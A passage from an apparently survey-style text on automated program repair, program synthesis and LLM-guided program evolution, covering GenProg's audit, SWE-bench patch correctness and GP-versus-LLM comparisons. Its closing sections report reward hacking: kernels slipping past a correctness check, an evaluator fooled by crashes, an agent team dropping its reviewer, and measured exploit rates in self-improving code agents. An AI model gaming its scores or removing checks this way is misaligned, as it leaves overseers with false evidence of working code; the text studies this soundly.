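The early version could delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap two statements. Swaps were up to ten times less successful than the other edits, so the 2012 version instead overwrites one statement with a copy of another. Crossover mixes the edits of two candidates. Both versions use 40 candidates and at most ten generations, which is very small for GP. To save time, the 2012 version tests each candidate on all the failing tests but only a random tenth of the passing ones, and runs the full suite only on candidates that pass all of those.

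The first candidate to pass every test typically contains at least ten times as many changes as it needs. GenProg therefore discards edits until removing any remaining one would make a test fail. The final patches from the early version averaged 5.1 lines. This makes them much easier to inspect, but GenProg identifies surplus edits using the same tests that guided the search.

### 55 of 105 defects

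In the 2012 study, Le Goues and colleagues searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs for changes that made a failing test pass. This gave them 105 defects, in programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They ran GenProg ten times on each defect, using rented Amazon computers, and it patched 55 of them. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, and the whole experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired defect.

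They compared two of the patches closely with the developers' own fixes. In one case, Python handled the year "70" wrongly. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing and the table those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the table, which was empty and harmless.

When Le Goues and colleagues let every run finish, GenProg produced 318 different patches. They wrote that they had not inspected every patch, and that developers would have to check any patch before using it. But their paper's subtitle is "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each", and other researchers repeated "55 out of 105" as a count of bugs fixed.

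### The 2015 audit

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked whether the patches were plausible and whether they were correct. A patch is plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite used to check it, and correct if it removes the defect without breaking wanted behaviour, including behaviour that no test covers.

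GenProg was supposed to accept only patches that passed the test suite, so every patch it reported should have been plausible. Qi and colleagues applied all 414 reported patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the suite's inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches were plausible, and 37 of the 55 defects had no plausible patch among those reported.

The main cause was tests that didn't check the program's output. In libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means success. A program can return that code even after writing a corrupted image. GenProg's evaluator accepted 155 libtiff patches, and 137 of them produced wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written these scripts, which were presumably good enough for people who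 weren't trying to make a broken program pass.

The script that runs PHP's tests is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the test script. If the script crashed, GenProg's evaluator counted the test as passed. GenProg had reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but only 5 of those had a plausible patch.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 defects. For each of the 105 incorrect patches, Qi and colleagues produced a test that the patched program fails, so the verdict doesn't depend on subjective judgment. They also found that 36 of the 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes in what the program did, not bugs. Without those, GenProg would still have correct repairs for at most 2 of the remaining 69.

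Two of the auditors, Long and Rinard, had built competing repair systems, so they had an interest in the result. However, the patches, new tests and analyses are public, and Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, gave feedback on a draft of the audit.

### Repair by deletion

Many of the plausible patches looked fairly complicated. Qi and colleagues read each one in context and found that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as a single deletion. They removed a statement or block, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that failing test pass without affecting the others.

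Some deletions were dangerous. One defect in libtiff was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version, through which a remote attacker could run code on the machine. In another program, the patches removed a check that was too strict but did prevent a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Other patches disabled ordinary functions, such as decompressing files.

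Deleting code isn't always wrong, as the Python date bug shows. Several patches stopped a program from releasing memory at the wrong moment by never releasing it. The program then slowly uses up memory but may run for a long time without crashing. Qi and colleagues note that human developers sometimes do the same.

They then built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It can force an `if` to always take the same branch, insert a `return`, or delete a statement. It has no population, crossover or random choice. Kali ranks the statements most likely to be related to the failure, takes the top 500, and tries its edits on them in a fixed order until the program passes every test. That gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier systems.

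The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems. RSRepair makes similar edits but searches at random, and AE searches in a fixed order. RSRepair's developers tried it on only 24 of the 105 defects.

| System | Defects with a reported patch | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
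| Kali | 27 | 27 | 3 |

Kali made 3 correct repairs and GenProg made 2, a difference too small to mean much. But Kali uses no evolution, so on these defects, evolving combinations of edits had no measurable advantage over trying deletions one at a time. For two of Kali's three correct repairs, the developers had also fixed the bug by just deleting an `if` statement.

Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as hints about where a bug is, not as fixes, because if removing code makes a failure disappear, that code is probably close to the fault. In 13 of the 24 cases where Kali's patch passed the tests but was wrong, it changed the same line as the developers' fix.

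### Stronger tests and no patches

An obvious response is to improve the tests. Qi and colleagues repaired the evaluator, made the libtiff scripts check the results, and added tests that exposed the plausible but wrong patches. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, with the same random seed.

GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, and all 13 were plausible but wrong. Qi and colleagues then wrote one more test for each of the two defects and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. No patch is better for a user than a wrong one, but GenProg still did not find a correct patch with the added tests.

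Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The correct patches may lie outside GenProg's search space, so no combination of its edits produces them. SPR, a repair system by Long and Rinard, can in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits can express only 3 of those 20 patches. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human developers, which found that existing lines of code could supply only 3% to 17% of them.

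The other explanation is that the score gives the search almost no guidance. Most of the defects have only one failing test. For example, if a program fails one of its 78 tests and that test counts double, the original program scores 77 and a complete repair scores 79. If the repair needs two edits, a candidate with only one of them will usually still fail the test and score 77. But a candidate that passes the failing test by removing a feature that one other test covers scores 78, so selection would favor it over the half-finished repair.

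Without intermediate scores, selection can't help much, and genetic programming becomes close to random search. RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg. Both explanations can be true, but the search space seems to be the bigger limit here, because even a perfect search method can't find a patch that its edits can't produce.

### What GenProg's authors had checked

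In their earlier paper, Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair as a patch that makes a program pass a set of tests, a definition they took from work by Rinard, who later co-wrote the audit. A plausible but wrong patch counts as a repair under this definition, but the patches for the 37 defects with no plausible patch don't, because they failed on the suite's own inputs.

Le Goues and colleagues had also looked for harm that the tests might miss. For three repairs to web software, they sent each program 100,000 random requests before and after the repair and found no new failures. They also tried ten variations of each original attack, and the repaired programs withstood all of them. This is good evidence that the repairs did more than block one specific malicious input. The random requests are weaker evidence that nothing else had broken, because one of the three repairs was the PHP patch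 that disabled single-character replacement, and the requests didn't reveal that loss. Le Goues and colleagues already knew about it from reading the patch.

Part of the disagreement is about which lost functionality matters. One early GenProg patch stopped a crash in the directory server openldap by deleting a loop that read long message tags. The patched server can handle only 127 different tags, which Le Goues and colleagues considered acceptable because openldap uses about 30. Qi and colleagues were harsher about GenProg's early results in general, judging the patches for 9 of 11 defects in two earlier papers to be wrong.

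According to GenProg's project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in the 2012 study. Claire Le Goues, the study's lead author, also co-wrote a careful study of how GenProg's patches go wrong.

### Patches judged by tests the search never saw

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used one set of tests to find a patch and a separate, held-out set to judge it, a method borrowed from machine learning. A patch that passes the first set but fails some of the second is overfitted.

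This needs programs with two thorough, independent test suites, and few programs have them. Smith and colleagues used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. The teacher's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long. For each assignment, the teacher wrote one suite from the requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of the teacher's solution.

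The researchers used GenProg to try to repair the 778 programs that passed some of the teacher's tests and failed others. For each program, they gave GenProg a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the teacher's tests, and ran it 20 times at each level, for 62,240 runs in total. GenProg found at least one patch for 466 programs. The researchers then ran the patched programs on the KLEE tests.

The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair (Smith and colleagues use its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. Patches were better when the search had more of the teacher's tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both systems were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

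One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It handled every case except the one where the third number is the median and the first is the largest, when it returned nothing. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the six KLEE tests, and one of the resulting patches added this rule near the top:

```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The same patch removed the condition that identified the first number as the median when the second was smaller and the third larger. The patched program passes all six tests. Only one of them, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The table shows this input and three from the teacher's suite.

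| Input | Right answer | Student's program | Patched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 (wrong) |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 (wrong) |

The student's program passed six of the teacher's seven tests, and the "repaired" version passed five. With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a final `return n3` for any input the program hadn't already handled. That patch is right for every input, since the third number is the only possible median by that point. Both patches pass all six KLEE tests, so GenProg had no basis for choosing between them.

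The KLEE tests were much worse than the teacher's tests for guiding repair. Patches that GenProg found with the KLEE tests did far worse on the teacher's tests than patches found with the teacher's tests did on the KLEE tests, even though the KLEE suite covered every branch of a correct solution. Full coverage only requires each branch to run at least once, and a wrong patch can easily pass a single test per branch.

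Smith and colleagues tested two plausible ways to reduce overfitting in GenProg's patches, and neither worked. They compared patches before and after minimisation and found no difference in overfitting. They also ran several patches for the same bug and chose each answer by vote, much as Feldt had hoped to do with evolved programs. Voting didn't significantly improve GenProg's results because the patches were too similar.

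The students overfitted too, and their own final submissions often failed held-out tests. The difference between their results and the repair systems' wasn't statistically significant. The students were beginners working on tiny programs, so this is weak evidence about professional developers. Still, passing a test suite is imperfect evidence that code from any source is correct.

Fixes can overfit their tests even when they aren't evolved. In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues found this in semantics-based repair, which analyses a program and constructs a fix that satisfies its tests instead of trying random edits.

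### Patches written by language-model agents

Many newer repair systems are agents, in which a language model reads the code, edits it and runs commands. Researchers have often compared them on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's patch passes a set of the project's tests, so "solved" means only that the patch is plausible.

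Unlike GenProg, an agent can read what the developers wanted in the issue description, and it can write new code. It also doesn't normally see the tests used to judge its patch, so it can't keep trying edits until those tests pass. Wrong patches should therefore be less common, but some can still pass weak tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench's check ignored test files that the developers hadn't changed when they fixed the issue. A patch could therefore break another part of the project and still count as a solution, even if an existing test would have caught the problem. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the study covered three systems, CodeStory, Learn-By-Interact and OpenHands, and on average 7.8% of their patches that had passed the benchmark's check were wrong when all available tests were run. At that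 rate, a system credited with solving 250 issues would have wrong patches for about 20 of them.

Even running every test can't expose a fault that no test covers. The audit therefore used a tool called PatchDiff to generate new tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' own fix behave differently. A person has to judge these differences, because the issue may allow more than one reasonable solution. Manual inspection confirmed that 28.6% of the patches with such differences were wrong.

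*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a similar result for an older system, SWE-agent with GPT-4. In a manual analysis of 251 patches, 12.75% (about 32) passed the tests but were wrong. The paper also describes evidence that models do worse on issues from outside SWE-bench, so some passing patches may come partly from memory.

These rates are far below GenProg's, where 105 of 110 plausible patches were wrong, but the programs, tests and checking methods all differed. They also describe systems from early 2025 or before, and newer agents may do better or worse. PatchDiff is most useful for auditing a benchmark, where every issue already has a developer's fix to compare with, because a new bug has no such fix.

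## Programs evolved from examples: size, generality and comparison with language models

A repair system starts with a human-written program and changes a few lines. GP's original setting is more demanding because the search has to build the whole program from examples of what it should do. Researchers call this program synthesis from examples.

### Two sets of small problems

Most of this research uses the same two benchmarks. Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published PSB1, the first Program Synthesis Benchmark, in 2015. Its 29 problems come from introductory computer science homework and include counting the odd numbers in a list and turning an exam score into a grade. Helmuth and Peter Kelly published PSB2 in 2021, with 25 harder problems from coding-challenge websites and programming courses.

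Each PSB2 problem comes with a million random examples and a small set of edge cases, which are unusual inputs that programs often get wrong. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each run the edge cases plus enough random examples to make 200 fitness cases, and holding out another 2,000 examples for testing. Researchers usually do 100 runs and count the problem as solved if at least one produces a program that passes everything, so a system that succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

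### Fitting the examples by accident

A PSB1 problem called Small or Large asks for a program that returns "small" for any whole number below 1,000, "large" for any number from 2,000 up, and an empty string for anything in between. Suppose the user supplies seven fitness cases: 0 and 980 (small), 1,020, 1,500 and 1,980 (empty), and 2,020 and 9,000 (large). Every program in this table gets all seven right. The other columns show how each would do on whole numbers from −10,000 to 9,999.

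| Program | Wrong answers out of 20,000 | Chance of passing 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the seven answers and returns an empty string for any other number | 18,996 | practically zero |
| Returns an empty string for 1,020, 1,500 and 1,980, and otherwise "small" below 1,500 and "large" from there up | 997 | practically zero |
| Uses 1,010 and 2,010 as the limits | 20 | 37% |

Held-out tests easily expose stored answers and special cases. Programs with slightly wrong limits, such as the evolved binary searches that failed on one key, are much harder to detect.

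Any lower limit from 981 to 1,020 fits the seven cases, as does any upper limit from 1,981 to 2,020. That makes 1,600 pairs of limits with a perfect score, and only one pair is right. Four more cases, at 999, 1,000, 1,999 and 2,000, would eliminate the other 1,599, which is why edge cases are valuable. They wouldn't eliminate a program that stores the answers, since it could store four more.

### Perfect scores that don't hold up

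Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, measured how often this happens on three PSB1 problems. They used grammar-guided GP, which can evolve programs in an ordinary language such as Python and follows its grammar so that every program is valid. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs that found a program with a perfect score on the fitness cases, and the second is the share that also passed the held-out tests.

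| Fitness cases | Count Odds | Grade | Small or Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43%, 28% | 83%, 4% | 94%, 2% |
| 50 | 59%, 46% | 86%, 12% | 79%, 11% |
| 100 | 70%, 64% | 81%, 23% | 91%, 35% |
| 200 | 83%, 81% | 93%, 45% | 89%, 43% |

With 25 cases, almost every run on Small or Large reached a perfect score, and almost all of those programs were wrong. Even with 200 cases, about half the programs with perfect scores on Grade and on Small or Large were wrong. Results on Count Odds were much better, probably because a wrong program rarely gets the right count by luck, whereas Small or Large has only three possible answers.

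Other systems and problems give very different rates of generalization. In the PushGP experiments by Helmuth and colleagues, 14 programs for the Super Anagrams problem passed all their fitness cases, but all 14 failed the held-out tests. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) used 200 list-processing problems. Ordinary GP solved 65 of them, and 57 of those solutions (88%) also worked on 100 new examples. The better version of the paper's method solved 141, and 133 of those solutions (94%) also worked on the new examples.

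More fitness cases clearly help, but someone has to work out the right answer for each one. Sobania and colleagues supplemented them with checks on how a program's outputs relate to each other, which also work on unlabelled inputs. For example, raising a student's score should never lower the grade. With 25 labelled cases and 175 of these checks, the share of runs that passed the held-out tests rose from 4% to 14% on the Grade problem but fell from 28% to 20% on Count Odds.

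Shorter programs also tend to generalise better. Helmuth and colleagues report that simplification helped most on PSB1's Median problem, where it improved generalisation by as much as 25%. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a similar pattern across 18 problems. About 80% of all the programs that fitted the fitness cases generalised perfectly, compared with 84% of the final, simplified programs. In the runs that reached the smallest program size, all the final programs generalised perfectly.

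How a system chooses parents also matters, and many recent systems use lexicase selection instead of tournaments. To choose a parent, the system puts the fitness cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. It then keeps the best of those on the next case, and continues until one program is left or the cases run out.

Suppose program A passes cases 1, 2 and 3 out of four, and program B passes only case 4. A tournament between them always picks A. Lexicase selection picks B whenever case 4 comes first, which is a quarter of the time, so code that handles a rare case is more likely to survive.

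According to Hernandez and colleagues, earlier PushGP experiments solved 13 PSB2 problems with standard lexicase selection and 17 with a variant that uses a random sample of the cases in each generation. The higher count is evidence that the search finds more solutions, not that a program with a perfect score is more likely to be correct.

### GP against Copilot

Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, compared GP with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on a language model. They gave Copilot a written description of each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of about ten suggestions was right. Copilot solved 24 PSB1 problems and 15 PSB2 problems, while GP solved 25 and 17. But the GP totals pooled results from many papers, and on the six PSB2 problems that only GP solved, it succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs.

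In *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 100 Copilot suggestions per problem, which they collected in June 2023.

| Benchmark | Copilot | PushGP | Grammar-guided GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSB1 (29 problems) | 26 | 25 | 17 |
| PSB2 (25 problems) | 20 | 17 | too few results |

The totals are close, but Copilot was much more reliable. Its success rate was significantly higher on 28 of the 54 problems, while PushGP's was significantly higher on only three. On Spin Words, where the program must reverse the longer words in a text, 96 of Copilot's 100 suggestions were right and no PushGP run succeeded. PushGP's largest lead was on X-Word Lines, where 91 of its 100 runs succeeded and only one Copilot suggestion was right.

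GP also requires more from its user. It may need 200 examples, and Sobania and colleagues point out that for a small problem, a programmer could write the function faster than the examples. A GP run can take hours or days, while Copilot answers in seconds. But training a large language model takes far more computing than a GP run.

Some of the answers may have been in Copilot's training data. When the researchers typed the first five words of the Coin Sums problem, Copilot continued the description and suggested a related function. Most of its correct programs for finding a greatest common divisor took more than ten seconds to run the tests. For a problem about logical expressions, its code passed the input straight to Python's `eval`, which will run any malicious code the input contains. A GP user can prevent this by leaving `eval` out of the building blocks.

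### Thirty lines for Fizz Buzz

The 2021 comparison called GP code "often bloated and difficult to understand". In 2024, Sobania and colleagues measured this on eight problems, using evolved Python programs from *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023). For Fizz Buzz, a common beginners' exercise, the median evolved program had about 30 lines and the median Copilot program about 9. They excluded PushGP because most of their measures mean little for Push code.

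One evolved program for Scrabble Score, which adds up the value of a word's letters, is 25 dense lines long and passes every test. Five of those lines calculate a number for a variable that the main loop then overwrites. Before then, the program uses the number only in operations on an empty string and an empty list, so it apparently has no effect. The program also strips spaces from the ends of the word three times in a row. Without the surplus code, it seems simply to look up each letter's value in a table the researchers supplied and add it to a total.

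Copilot's program for the same problem is a long chain of `if` statements that is easy to follow. But Copilot's Scrabble programs had higher cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure that counts the decision branches in a program, than the evolved ones, which is another case where a simple count is a poor guide to readability.

About 96% of the evolved programs had a structure that no other program for the same problem shared, compared with 28% of Copilot's. Sobania and colleagues take this as a sign that GP can find novel strategies. Some of the variety is probably only in surplus code, since two programs count as different even if they differ only in an intron.

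### Giving both the same information

Copilot worked from descriptions and GP worked from examples, so these comparisons partly measured which kind of information was more useful. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on PSB2 with examples only, with a description only, and with both. The table shows how many of the 25 problems each system solved at least once in 100 attempts.

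| System and information | 200 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 |

Given only examples, PushGP and GPT-4o performed about equally well. PushGP solved five problems that GPT-4o never did, although on four of them it succeeded so rarely that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Together they solved 23 problems. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that GP is most useful when a user has examples but can't describe how the program should work.

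GPT-4o had one disadvantage in this test: it gave a single answer per attempt and could not run or correct it, while PushGP scored its candidates for up to 1,200 generations. Newer systems remove that restriction. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) has language models repeatedly debug their own programs, ranks the candidates on PSB2's fitness cases, and keeps the held-out tests for the final result.

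The GPT-4o version in the comparison dates from August 2024, and researchers now give language models much larger tasks. *SpecFirst* (2026) uses ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild one of 200 real command-line programs, such as the database SQLite or the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, so it can generate as many input-output examples as it likes. There are 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program. Nobody would expect PushGP to attempt tasks this large, and even agents have had limited success with them.

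### Has anyone evolved a large program?

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, argued that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He drew on a 2009 critique by John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, who found that few GP papers reported evolving programs that could use loops and memory, and that the evolved programs had at most two nested loops. He also quoted a survey in which GP researchers complained about toy problems.

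Yampolskiy's most striking example is a 2017 preprint whose system needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans". He admitted that it might be unfair to single out an unreviewed paper, but considered the paper highly representative.

He blamed a lack of computing power and the fact that a small change to a working program usually breaks it, so selection has no gradual path to follow. The computing argument is weaker, because much of it compares supercomputers with the estimated processing power of all life on Earth. That comparison is little help in estimating how much computing it would take to evolve, say, a payroll program.

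Koza argued in 2010 that GP produces more intricate results as computers get faster. His group's longest run lasted 28.8 days and produced two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy replied that random search would also cover more of the space with more computing, and that such results are optimised designs rather than software. Michael Orlov and Moshe Sipper, who evolve Java programs, expected programming by evolution to become common in about fifty years.

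Hernandez and colleagues defend GP as a complement to language models, but this doesn't address the complaint about size. The PSB results don't address it either, since an experienced programmer could probably write most of those programs in a few minutes. Langdon evolved trees with hundreds of millions of nodes, but they consisted almost entirely of code that did nothing. GenProg worked on programs with millions of lines, but people had written nearly all of those lines.

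The evidence that evolved code is hard to read therefore comes from small algorithms, such as binary search and adding up letter values. How the difficulty grows with size is largely untested. The difficulty could grow faster than the program, because a line like `INDEX := M1` might affect any of thousands of others. It could also grow more slowly if a larger program had to be built from reusable parts that a reader would only need to learn once.

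## Evolution in which a language model writes the changes

In LLM-guided evolution, a large language model (LLM) replaces random crossover and mutation. The method can now produce programs of several hundred lines. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, made it widely known. A person wrote a program with one short function left open, an LLM wrote versions of that function, and an evaluator scored each version on a mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change much larger pieces of code. It is proprietary, so much of the detailed evidence comes from similar open-source systems. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three of them, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and routing data.

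### One round of the search

One of the ten problems was load balancing. Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Popular experts get far more work, so a load balancer makes extra copies of them and assigns each copy to a graphics processor (GPU). Cheng and colleagues started from DeepSeek's open-source balancer, which took 693 milliseconds to rearrange the experts.

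A person supplies this starting program and the evaluator, which here was a 168-line simulator. It gave equal weight to how evenly the GPUs shared the work and how fast the balancer ran. Each round has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs.
2. It builds a prompt that contains the problem, the scoring criteria, the parent's code and results, and some other programs from the archive. In these experiments OpenEvolve added three high-scoring programs and two chosen for variety.
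3. The LLM proposes a change. It can replace particular passages, which programmers call a diff, or rewrite the whole file.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and records its score, often with feedback such as error messages.
5. The system decides whether to keep the program in the archive, where it can become a parent or an example in a later prompt.

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve divide their programs among several "islands" that evolve mostly separately and occasionally exchange programs. They also sort programs into a grid by features and keep the best program in each cell. OpenEvolve's default features are complexity and diversity, so a short program can survive even when a longer one scores higher. Classical GP needs a separate size control to get that effect.

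ShinkaEvolve produced a much faster load balancer. It sorts the experts from busiest to least busy, numbers their positions from 0, and calculates which GPU each expert goes to. A simplified version of the rule follows.

```
block  = position // number_of_gpus
offset = position %  number_of_gpus
if block is even:  gpu = offset
otherwise:         gpu = number_of_gpus - 1 - offset
```

With four GPUs, the first four experts go to GPUs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the next four go to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The original program looked for the least-loaded GPU each time it placed an expert, but this rule can place all the experts at once. The new program took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for an unpublished balancer from a leading AI company, and shared the work about as evenly.

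### What the language model changes

An LLM needs far fewer attempts than random variation. Cheng and colleagues stopped each run after 100 rounds, whereas even a modest classical run scores 50,000 programs. Most of their runs took a few hours and cost less than $30.

The LLM's changes also follow human coding habits, with meaningful variable names, calls to standard libraries and known methods. One evolved balancer used Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states, to set the number of copies of each expert. A reader who recognises the method can look it up, which was not possible with Thompson's tone detector.

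Sometimes the LLM may remember an answer. On a problem about ordering database transactions, OpenEvolve started from a random ordering and arrived at the best published method. Cheng and colleagues think the paper describing that method was probably in the model's training data. When they changed the problem to one with no published solution, OpenEvolve found a schedule that took 60% less time than the published method's, so memory doesn't explain all the results.

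An LLM can also make several changes that only work together, which random mutation very rarely does. This helps the search find genuine improvements, but also exploits that need two coordinated edits.

Finally, the LLM has information about the evaluator, which random crossover doesn't use. Its prompt describes the scoring and may include the simulator's code, so the model could work out where the test is weak. The cases below don't establish that it did, because an ordinary coding habit or a careless edit can produce the same exploit.

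### The same weak points as before

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system that evolves GPU kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's calculations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran more than 50 times faster.

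The system was supposed to keep only kernels whose output matched PyTorch's. Soon after the release, outside users found kernels that did not perform as claimed. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

A flaw of this kind can arise because newly allocated memory may still hold old data. If an evaluator has just calculated the right answer and freed the memory holding it, a kernel might receive the same block, write nothing to it and appear to return the right answer. It would also be extremely fast, since it did no work.

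The design of the search would then help such a kernel spread. Lange and colleagues gave the LLM up to five example kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. A kernel that skipped computation would come last, as the best example to imitate. In classical GP an exploit spreads through copying, but here it can also spread through the prompt. Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a new benchmark because existing ones had "exploitable loopholes".

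The load balancer had a simpler loophole. Its balance score was the average GPU load divided by the largest GPU load, so 1 was perfect. Some candidates scored well by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. To see why this could work, suppose there are four GPUs and eight experts with loads of 80, 40, 30, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5.

| Arrangement | Load counted on each GPU | Balance score |
|---|---|---|
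| All eight experts, in the back-and-forth order | 85, 45, 40, 30 | 0.59 |
| Only the busiest expert, with a copy on every GPU | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.00 |

The second arrangement leaves seven experts without a place to run, but the balance score does not account for them. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert. GenProg's sorting program that returned an empty list had exploited the same kind of gap in scoring.

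Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, had the opposite problem, a program that kept too much. A language model stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, it has read, and this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. They used OpenEvolve to search for a policy that discards most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. At 88% compression, for example, a policy must choose about 490 of 4,096 tokens to keep.

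A policy scores each token and keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. One mutation deleted `[-k:]`, the Python code that selects the last k items of a list, so the program returned every token. The language model therefore kept its whole cache and answered accurately. The evaluator measured accuracy but didn't check how many tokens remained, so it gave the program a high score. Poudel and colleagues now reject any policy that returns the wrong number of tokens.

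Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve partly to improve a prompt that generates attacks on Gemini, so that they could test Gemini's defences. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote attacks so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted the missing response as a successful attack, just as GenProg's evaluator had counted crashed PHP tests as passes. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure, but say that surprises like this were common.

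In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the evolving program was a team of LLM agents that write software together. The evaluator counted the team's coordination failures and gave it a score of 1/(1 + failures). In one run, the search could change which agents were in the team, and it removed the agent that checked the others' work. This eliminated the checking failures that had lowered the score. But the team completed only 30% of the programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best team from a run with a narrower scope.

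### How often the score misleads

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures this for LLM agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score. "Reward hacking" is the usual name in machine learning for exploiting a score. The study covers three frontier models, five agent configurations and thousands of runs on the benchmarks KernelBench (the 250 GPU tasks that Sakana had used) and ALE-Bench (algorithm-optimisation problems).

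The agents could see their results on one set of tests, while the researchers held out another set. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. This was more common in longer runs, with the share rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Some of these could be ordinary overfitting or measurement noise rather than exploits like the load balancer that ignored most of its experts. Suppose every candidate is equally good but each measurement includes random error. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.5. A search that keeps the highest score can therefore show steadily rising scores even when the candidates aren't improving. For a user, the result is much the same as with an exploit,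 since the new code is no better than the old on the tests that matter.

The study also tested having the agent criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. This reduced the problem by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on KernelBench, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings. So a model's ability to reason about its own code is not a dependable safeguard. *SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, reprints the study as an earlier version of the same work.

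*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found a trend in the other direction, in an experiment that evolved the agents themselves. The search rewrote the code that surrounds the LLM and kept the versions with the best grades. When the researchers tested successive agents on 38 kernel-writing cases that had played no part in selection, reward hacking was less frequent in later versions. They can't tell which rewrites caused the decline. The result doesn't contradict the higher rates in longer runs, because it measures how agents behave on new tasks, whereas those rates compare visible and held-out scores as a single piece of code is optimised. It shows that selecting agents on a score doesn't necessarily make them more inclined to exploit one.

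### Small edits and full rewrites

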